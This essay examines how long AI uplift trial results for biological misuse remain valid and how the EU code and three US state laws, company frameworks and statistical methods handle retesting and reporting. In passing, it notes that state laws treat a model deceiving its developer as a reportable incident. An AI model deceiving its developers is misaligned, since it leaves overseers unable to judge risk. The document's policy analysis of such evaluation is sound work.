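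One example that fits uplift studies especially well covers developments that "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted", which could include changes the developer had no part in. However, the code defines external validity as letting results serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". An uplift result is about what people achieve, and people can improve while the model behaves the same, so a developer could argue that its trial was still externally valid in the code's sense. The AI Office could reasonably reply that the same example also covers anything that suggests the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate".

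The code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models "at least every six months", but they can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what its tools and setting allow it to do) haven't changed. This exception removes the deadline for unchanged models, although that is where regular updates are most useful for catching changes in users and their surroundings. Signatories must still respond when evidence is undermined, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The code makes this more likely by requiring monitoring after release, including free access for independent evaluators.

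If a developer deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the new assessment before making the change available. For changes it didn't cause, it only has to update the report "within a reasonable amount of time".

Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin that accounts for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". A developer could use such a margin to calculate a period of reliance:

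period = (uplift limit − upper end of the interval) / (fastest plausible growth in uplift per month)

The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval was 6.9 percentage points. If a developer's limit were ten points and uplift could grow by half a point a month, the result could be relied on for about six months (3.1 / 0.5). That period would have ended in February 2026, the month the paper came out. The growth rate is a guess, but a developer that sets any fixed period implicitly makes a similar guess.

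### Borrowing evidence from another model

A signatory can sometimes avoid the six-monthly updates and the need for outside evaluators by showing that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

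This is a sensible rule for a smaller, weaker version of a model that people have already studied. It is less reliable for two different models, because models with equal scores can help novices by different amounts. The developer has to consider known differences, but it may not discover a difference in how much the model helps novices until people use it.

The comparison also relies on the old trial's result, which may be out of date. A 2027 model could be no more capable than a 2025 model, yet both could give more uplift in 2027 than the 2025 trial found. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the assessments it skipped, which is a long time if the original evidence was wrong. A model released before the code was published can even serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, if the developer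 knows enough about it and has no other reason to think it unsafe.

The chapter does not require developers to run an uplift trial or to repeat one. It lists human uplift studies as one example of a possible evaluation method, and developers needn't redo parts of earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". A recently updated report can therefore rely on a two-year-old trial.

The code will need updating too. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the chairs who led the drafting ask for regular reviews, such as every two years. They also warn that the AI Act's compute threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, could cover hundreds within a few years.

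### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), developers must review the framework at least once a year, and must publish and justify any "material modification" within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text closely follows California's law, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to review its framework "at least once per year", update it "as appropriate", and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a new or "substantially modified"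 model.

Developers decide for themselves what counts as substantially modified. New York requires the framework to describe how they decide, along with "any criteria that trigger updates". A developer could state that a new agent tool or a jump in a benchmark score will trigger a new assessment, or it could set much vaguer criteria.

Illinois adopted nearly the same clauses in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one.

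The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, limits the audit to "compliance with the requirements of this Section". An auditor could therefore approve a developer that relies on a three-year-old trial if the developer's framework allows it. But if the framework commits the developer to a new trial every year, the auditor can check whether the trial was run, so the developer would find it much harder to break such a specific commitment unnoticed.

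| Rule | In effect | Regular review | When the model changes | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025 | Model report every six months, with exceptions; framework every 12 months | Developer completes a new assessment before making the change available | Incidents, near misses, undermined evidence |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework every year | New report for a new or "substantially modified" model | Incident report within 15 days |
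| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Framework every year | As in California | Incident report within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Framework and audit every year | As in California | Incident report within 72 hours |

The state laws' incident rules do little to limit how long a result may be relied on. Developers have to report an incident to the state, but the incident rules don't require them to redo their evaluations. The definition of an incident is also narrow. In New York and Illinois, every kind involves actual harm except one, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A trial that found uplift had doubled wouldn't count as an incident, but under the EU code it could require a new assessment.

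### Retesting in company frameworks

Companies used retesting intervals before these laws existed. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The 2024 version lengthened that interval to six months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

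A compute trigger has the advantage of speeding up when development does. In the earlier example where normal progress multiplied a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a fourfold increase would take

12 × ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 7.6 months

At double that rate of progress, it would take 3.8 months. A six-month time limit would be reached first at the slower rate but second at the faster one, which is a good argument for having both.

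OpenAI's 2025 framework relies more on changes in use. The company reassesses an existing model if it significantly changes how people can access the model, for example by publishing the weights, and the old assessment no longer reasonably applies.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite put more weight on regular risk reports, published every three to six months. A risk report covers threats and safeguards as well as what the models can do, so it can reflect changes outside the company that a compute trigger would miss. But, as under the EU code, a new report doesn't require a new human trial.

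### Trials every six months

In METR's February 2026 account of the laboratory trial, Luca Righetti, who helped to run it, suggests running in-depth human trials about twice a year, and more often over time. Companies would continue to test each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would help show whether those benchmarks are still meaningful.

Righetti argues that money isn't the main obstacle. He compares the trial's $1.9 million cost with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Evaluators can reuse a benchmark on each new model, but he points out that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, which makes the yearly costs more similar. AI companies could pool funds for the trials, or government institutes could run them.

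Staff would be harder to find. The trial took four people more than a year, so starting another one every six months would mean running at least two at once, with eight or more people. Righetti expects experienced teams to work faster but thinks they will still need excellent people, especially in operations.

He also writes that adding another AI model to a trial is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. That is true of the logistics, but splitting the same participants into more groups makes each comparison less precise. If the 153 participants had been in three equal groups instead of two, the interval for each comparison would have been about 22% wider, and the intervals were already too wide to rule out a doubling. To test more models properly, researchers would need to recruit more people.

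Righetti limits the proposal to releases that are meaningfully reversible. If a trial finds a problem with a model that people reach through the developer's servers, the developer can strengthen the safeguards. He thinks a few months of higher risk may then be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal doesn't work if the developer can't undo the release, if the possible harm between trials is too great, or if the next trial is too far away. He also wants companies to have tested safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them, because building them afterwards would delay the response.

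### Why reversibility matters

The tax office could close its helpline but keep the staff in other jobs and the phone number active. If a new study then found more incorrect returns, it could reopen the line within a week. If the office dismissed everyone and sold the building, the same study would be little help to taxpayers for a year or more. The evidence for closing the line could be equally good in both cases, but a mistake would last much longer in the second.

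Suppose two developers release equally capable models, and for each model there is a 5% chance that the tests missed a serious danger. A dangerous model would cause an expected $10 million of harm a month. One developer runs a new trial every six months and can withdraw its model. The other has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and people will keep using their copies for 60 months.

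expected harm = chance of a missed danger × harm per month × months exposed

| Release | Months exposed if dangerous | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can withdraw it, and the next trial is certain to find the danger | 6 | $3 million |
| Developer can withdraw it, but each trial has a 36% chance of finding the danger | About 16 | About $8 million |
| Developer can't withdraw it | 60 | $30 million |

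The 36% is the laboratory trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If each trial has only that chance, testing every six months leaves a dangerous model in use for 16 months on average, so a reversible release gives much less protection than one might expect from the schedule. Any delay between finishing a trial and acting on it would add to that time.

The developer that published its weights could run as many trials, but they wouldn't shorten the exposure. To reduce its expected harm to $3 million, it would have to cut the chance of a missed danger from 5% to 0.5% before the release. A permanent release therefore needs stronger evidence at the start, and possibly a wide margin for improvements in tools and users' skill over the next five years.

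Few releases are completely reversible. A user who has learned a dangerous method keeps that knowledge after the model goes offline, and theft of the weights can make a reversible release permanent. A safety case that relies on withdrawing the model should include evidence that the developer can and will withdraw it.

### Open-weight releases

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, after running two kinds of uplift study. In one, 62 employees attempted hacking exercises, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In the other, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without it. Meta reported no significant uplift in either.

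A finding of no significant uplift over six hours is weak support for a decision with no end date. Everyone in the hacking study worked without the model first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The other study measured written plans. Even if both studies had been perfect, they would have shown only what people could do with Llama 3.1 in 2024, and anyone with a copy could keep improving the model.

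For the August 2025 release of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible instead of testing people. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The altered model scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had not rated High in either area. In biology, it scored slightly higher than existing open-weight models.

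This kind of worst-case test is better suited to a permanent release, because it measures some of what an attacker could do to the model later. It can also account for outside changes that a test of the ordinary model would miss. But OpenAI used the training methods and tools available in August 2025, and attackers can use later ones. The test's conclusion also depends on o3 being below the High threshold. If it isn't, a model somewhat weaker than o3 could still be dangerous. The test also had no participants, so it couldn't measure how much the model would help people.

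### What is already available

Defenders of open releases reply that the calculation should count only the risk a model adds. If people can already download an equally useful model, publishing or withdrawing another changes little. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 is evidence for this kind of argument.

The argument is right about how to count exposure, and counting this way can greatly reduce the total. If somebody else would have published an equivalent model 12 months later, the open release in the example adds 12 months of exposure rather than 60, and its expected harm falls from $30 million to $6 million. Rapid progress makes an open model's old tests less reliable, but it can also shorten the exposure, because better models may replace the model long before anyone would have withdrawn it.

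Two models with the same test scores may not be equally available to an attacker. One might run on a laptop while the other needs expensive servers, or one might be easier to fine-tune. The comparison also shouldn't rely on a model that its developer could still withdraw or restrict. If every company assumes that a competitor will soon publish something similar, each can call its own contribution small, even though together they make dangerous help available years earlier.

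The official rules differ in how they treat this argument. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it. New York and Illinois exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible, but only if it comes "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore use the exclusion if a textbook contains the same information, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

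## Stating the limits of a result

A scope statement is a sentence or two that gives the model, numbers and date behind a result. Without one, the eight-week laboratory trial could easily be reduced to the headline "AI does not help novices in the lab", and a reader in 2029 would have no reason to think it was out of date.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines from 2026, includes a template for such statements. The writer fills in the people and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change and its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually claims too much. For the laboratory trial, the statement could be:

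> Between June and August 2025, 153 Boston-area adults with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete three core tasks in making a harmless virus. Half were offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without safety classifiers, as well as the internet. The share who finished was an estimated 1.4 percentage points lower in this half than in the other (95% interval for the difference −9.9 to +6.9).

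Some details can stay in the paper. For example, Hong and colleagues report that four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools to help with the study. Excluding these four didn't change any conclusions, so a decision-maker doesn't need to know about them.

It also helps to list the questions that the result can and can't answer.

| Question | Does the trial answer it? |
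|---|---|
| Did the models of mid-2025 give novices like these an advantage of more than ten points? | Yes, probably not |
| How many people does a follow-up trial need? | Partly, since it gives a completion rate to plan with |
| Does AI double a novice's chance of finishing? | No, the interval includes a doubling |
| Do trained people gain more than novices? | No, none took part |
| Is it safe to release a particular model in 2027? | No, nobody in the trial used it |

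### Reporting standards

Readers can write a scope statement for someone else's study only if the published report contains the necessary details. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which came out in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts, has 28 criteria for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The score measures how well a developer describes a test, so a report on a poor test can still score well.

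*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers helped write the standard, and the companies published their reports before it existed. There were seven criteria that none of the reports met even partly. For example, none specified concrete results that would have changed its conclusions about what the model could do.

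Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model has to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would conclude that the newer model was no better at virology.

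STREAM's criteria don't cover uplift studies, but an appendix gives provisional advice based on interviews with people who have run them. Under that advice, researchers should report how they chose the task, what they counted as a "novice", and how large an effect their study could detect. They should also report how much AI training and experience participants had, which models they used, whether safeguards were on, and what the researchers did to stop cheating. Many interviewees doubted that written tasks are a good proxy for a realistic threat, so researchers who use them should explain why.

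### What each kind of validity allows

The 2026 guidelines include a table of permitted inferences, which sets out what researchers can and can't conclude from each strength of a study. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| If the study has | Researchers can conclude that | They still can't conclude that |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The score measures the ability they care about | AI changed that ability |
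| Internal validity | AI access caused the difference | Other people or models would show the same difference |
| External validity | The effect holds for the people, tasks and models they name | It holds for everyone, or for future models |
| Sound statistics | The effect lies within a stated range | It matters in practice, or a non-significant result means no effect |
| Transparency | Other people can check the work | The work is correct |

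The table is useful for checking individual sentences. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped some participants more than others at growing cells, and "identified no subgroups showing substantially different treatment effects". This doesn't show that experience with AI makes no difference, because the trial had little chance of detecting a difference between subgroups. It was too small to detect many effects that would matter, and according to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself.

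Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves studies. According to the guidelines, they need expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to inform policy, so a developer shouldn't present compliance with them as proof that a trial is sound.

### Grading indirect evidence

Panels that write medical treatment guidelines often use GRADE, a well-established system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. The panel lowers the rating for flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs that some studies went unpublished, or indirectness. Evidence is indirect if the patients, treatment, comparison or outcome differ from those the panel is asking about.

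The rating depends on the question, so the same trial can provide fairly good evidence for one decision and very poor evidence for another. A panel might rate the laboratory trial like this:

| Question | Reasons to lower the rating | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Did the models of mid-2025 raise novices' completion of these tasks by more than ten points? | Imprecision | Moderate |
| Will a 2027 model do so? | Imprecision, a different model, more practised users | Low or very low |
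| Will a 2027 model help trained attackers? | All of the above, plus different people and tasks | Very low |

GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. In 2006 the World Health Organization had to advise doctors on treating H5N1 bird flu, but the trials of the antiviral drug oseltamivir had involved patients with seasonal flu. A panel rated the certainty of the evidence as very low but still strongly recommended the drug, because bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. A company can likewise add safeguards based on weak evidence, as long as it admits that the evidence is weak.

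### Worst-case bounds

A rating of "very low" doesn't tell anyone how far wrong a number could be. Suppose the participants in a trial resemble 70% of the people a developer is worried about, and 10% of these participants succeed with AI. Nobody has studied the other 30%. Their success rate has to be between 0% and 100%, so the overall rate must lie between two limits:

Lowest = (0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 0%) = 7%

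Highest = (0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 100%) = 37%

The economist Charles Manski developed this method of calculating bounds without making assumptions about the people a study missed. The gap between the bounds is 30 points because 30% of the target group is missing, and recruiting more participants of the same kind won't narrow it. For uplift, the gap is 60 points because AI could in principle help everyone in the missing group or harm everyone in it.

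Bounds this wide are often useless on their own, but they show how much a narrower answer depends on assumptions. If experts are confident that no more than 40% of the missing group would succeed, the upper bound falls from 37% to 19%. Manski points out that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Anyone who doubts the 40% can recalculate the upper bound with a different figure.

The same method works for people who drop out. In the laboratory trial, 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the internet group left early or missed too many sessions. The published counts imply that two of them in each group had already succeeded at growing cells. The table shows what could have happened if all 25 had attended regularly. Its figures for the core sequence are based on the assumption that all nine people who finished the sequence attended regularly.

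| Outcome | Reported difference | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | +13.6 points | +0.4 points | +27.9 points |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | −17.2 points | +15.5 points |

Poor attendance alone can't explain the AI group's lead at growing cells, because even in the worst case that group would still match the other. But poor attendance could have hidden a large effect in either direction on the core sequence. These ranges don't account for chance, which would widen both.

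### Tipping-point analysis

A tipping-point analysis shows how different the target group would have to be from the study participants to change the decision. Statisticians often use it in drug trials when patients drop out.

In the example with the missing 30%, the answer depends on how high a success rate the developer will accept:

| Highest acceptable success rate | What would put the target group above it |
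|---|---|
| 5% | It is already above, whatever the missing 30% would do |
| 15% | More than 27% of the missing group succeed |
| 40% | Nothing, because the overall rate can't exceed 37% |

The 27% comes from solving 7% + (0.3 × x) = 15%. Experts may not know the missing group's success rate but still be able to judge whether it could exceed 27%. If the missing people are trained biologists, 27% is quite plausible, and the developer shouldn't rely on the trial. If they have less experience than the participants, a rate that high would be surprising.

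The tipping point should also allow for chance. If the trial had 100 participants and ten succeeded, the 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. If the true rate is at the upper end, the tipping point for the missing group falls from 27% to about 9%. The decision would then change even if the missing people succeeded slightly less often than the 10% observed in the trial, so the developer needs a larger trial more than it needs the experts' opinion.

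### Deciding beforehand what a result would mean

Researchers often preregister a trial, which means publishing or depositing their plan before they have results. The plan usually fixes how they will calculate the result. Decision-makers can also preregister an interpretation by writing down what they will do for each possible result.

STREAM recommends that developers state before testing, publicly or to a credible third party, how the results will affect a model's risk level. In its sample text, a developer tells British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise the risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points.

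The sample doesn't specify whether the estimate itself has to reach 30 points or only the upper end of its interval. Under the three-of-five rule, even an uplift of 60 points wouldn't raise the risk level on its own. An institute that received this plan in advance could object to both points before anyone knew which answer would suit the developer.

Writing the rule down before spending $1.9 million on a trial can also show that the trial isn't worth running. Suppose a developer will relax its safeguards only if the whole interval for uplift lies below five points. In a trial with the size and completion rate of the 2025 laboratory trial, the interval would extend about eight points above the estimate. The AI group would therefore have to do at least three points worse than the internet group before the developer could relax its safeguards.

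The plan should also cover failed trials. If nobody decides beforehand how much AI use in the control group would invalidate a trial, people may find that flaw only in trials whose results they dislike. Decision-makers can still change their interpretation when they learn something new, but they should disclose the change.

### The dispute over significance testing

The 2026 guidelines set a P value threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI causes an effect. The stated reason is that false positives are a particular danger in a young field, because early studies set precedents and researchers can analyse the same data in many ways. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

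*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports on a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. It argues that formal testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. It recommends that researchers instead describe in detail what people did and where AI helped or misled them.

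In the pilot, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt at a three-day laboratory task, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, the group using it would still do at least this much better about a quarter of the time. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded and all five without it had failed, a two-sided test would have given a P value of 0.008, which does not meet the stricter standard.

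That standard protects against only one kind of mistake. Suppose a study is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous uplift at the usual significance level.

| Significance level | Chance of a false alarm if AI has no effect | Chance of missing the dangerous uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 50% |

Under the stricter rule, a developer that treats "not significant" as "safe" would falsely reassure people half the time. Researchers can restore the lost power by recruiting more participants. To detect a doubling of the laboratory trial's completion rate with 90% power, they would need about 600 participants per group instead of 350.

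The problem largely disappears if the developer has to prove that uplift is below a limit. The guidelines suggest considering this approach, called equivalence testing, when researchers expect little or no effect. A stricter significance level then makes it harder, not easier, to claim that a model is safe. The laboratory trial's 95% interval stays below a limit of ten points, but its 99.5% interval, which matches a significance level of 0.005, extends above it, to about +11.5.

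The Los Alamos researchers are right that a P value explains very little. During preparations, an earlier version of the AI system kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. A safety team can use that observation, which no significance test would have produced. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more participants, and random assignment stops it from systematically favouring one group. Their other argument, that regulators don't currently need a yes-or-no answer from these studies, is weaker for developers, who eventually have to decide whether to release a model.

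The pilot's report also gives a rule of thumb for sample size. If a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should have about 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that occur about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, they would have only a 63% chance of seeing even one such success, and they would need about 300 for a 95% chance. Even a study that only describes its results needs a large sample if the events that matter are rare.

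For a safety decision, comparing an interval with a limit set in advance is more useful than a P value or a description alone. The description is most useful later, for judging whether a newer model would remove the obstacles that stopped people.

### Whether anyone reads the caveats

Researchers' own summaries of their results seem to matter a great deal, even for people who read only the headline. In a 2014 study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases about health research with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. When a press release exaggerated what animal research meant for humans, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. The comparison wasn't randomized, and some findings may be easier to exaggerate, but the gap is very large.

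The main claim should therefore include the most important limit. A headline for the laboratory trial could be "AI gave lab novices no large advantage in 2025, but a small trial can't rule out a doubling". Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" and "Novice" in their paper's title, so anyone who cites the full title passes on the date and the type of participant.

A long list of caveats can also protect the writer more than the reader. A company can announce "no significant uplift" in a launch post and put the uncertainty interval on page 90 of a technical report, and nobody can accuse it of hiding anything. Reviewers should judge the sentence that people will repeat. Tipping-point analysis helps to choose which caveat belongs in that sentence by showing which differences would change the decision.

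### What developers can't publish

Some details would help attackers. For example, they could use a full account of where novices got stuck, and which advice got them past it, as a guide. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse, so this problem will come up often.

STREAM suggests that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues gave credit for details that a company withheld for security reasons if a third party had vouched for them. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions, but they make a similar exception because a list of assumptions could alert attackers to new threats.

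A third party's statement is only as useful as what it covers. "We reviewed the study" could mean that someone spent an hour reading a summary. In a better statement, the reviewers would confirm that they saw the tasks and the raw results, and give their opinion on whether the tasks represent steps an attacker would need. They should also disclose who paid them.

Most of a scope statement isn't sensitive. An attacker gains little from learning the dates, the number of participants, their general background, the comparison or the width of the interval. The model's name may be a commercial secret before launch, but not afterwards. A developer could also publicly register that a trial had started, without describing its tasks. Outsiders would then know to ask about the result if none had appeared a year later.
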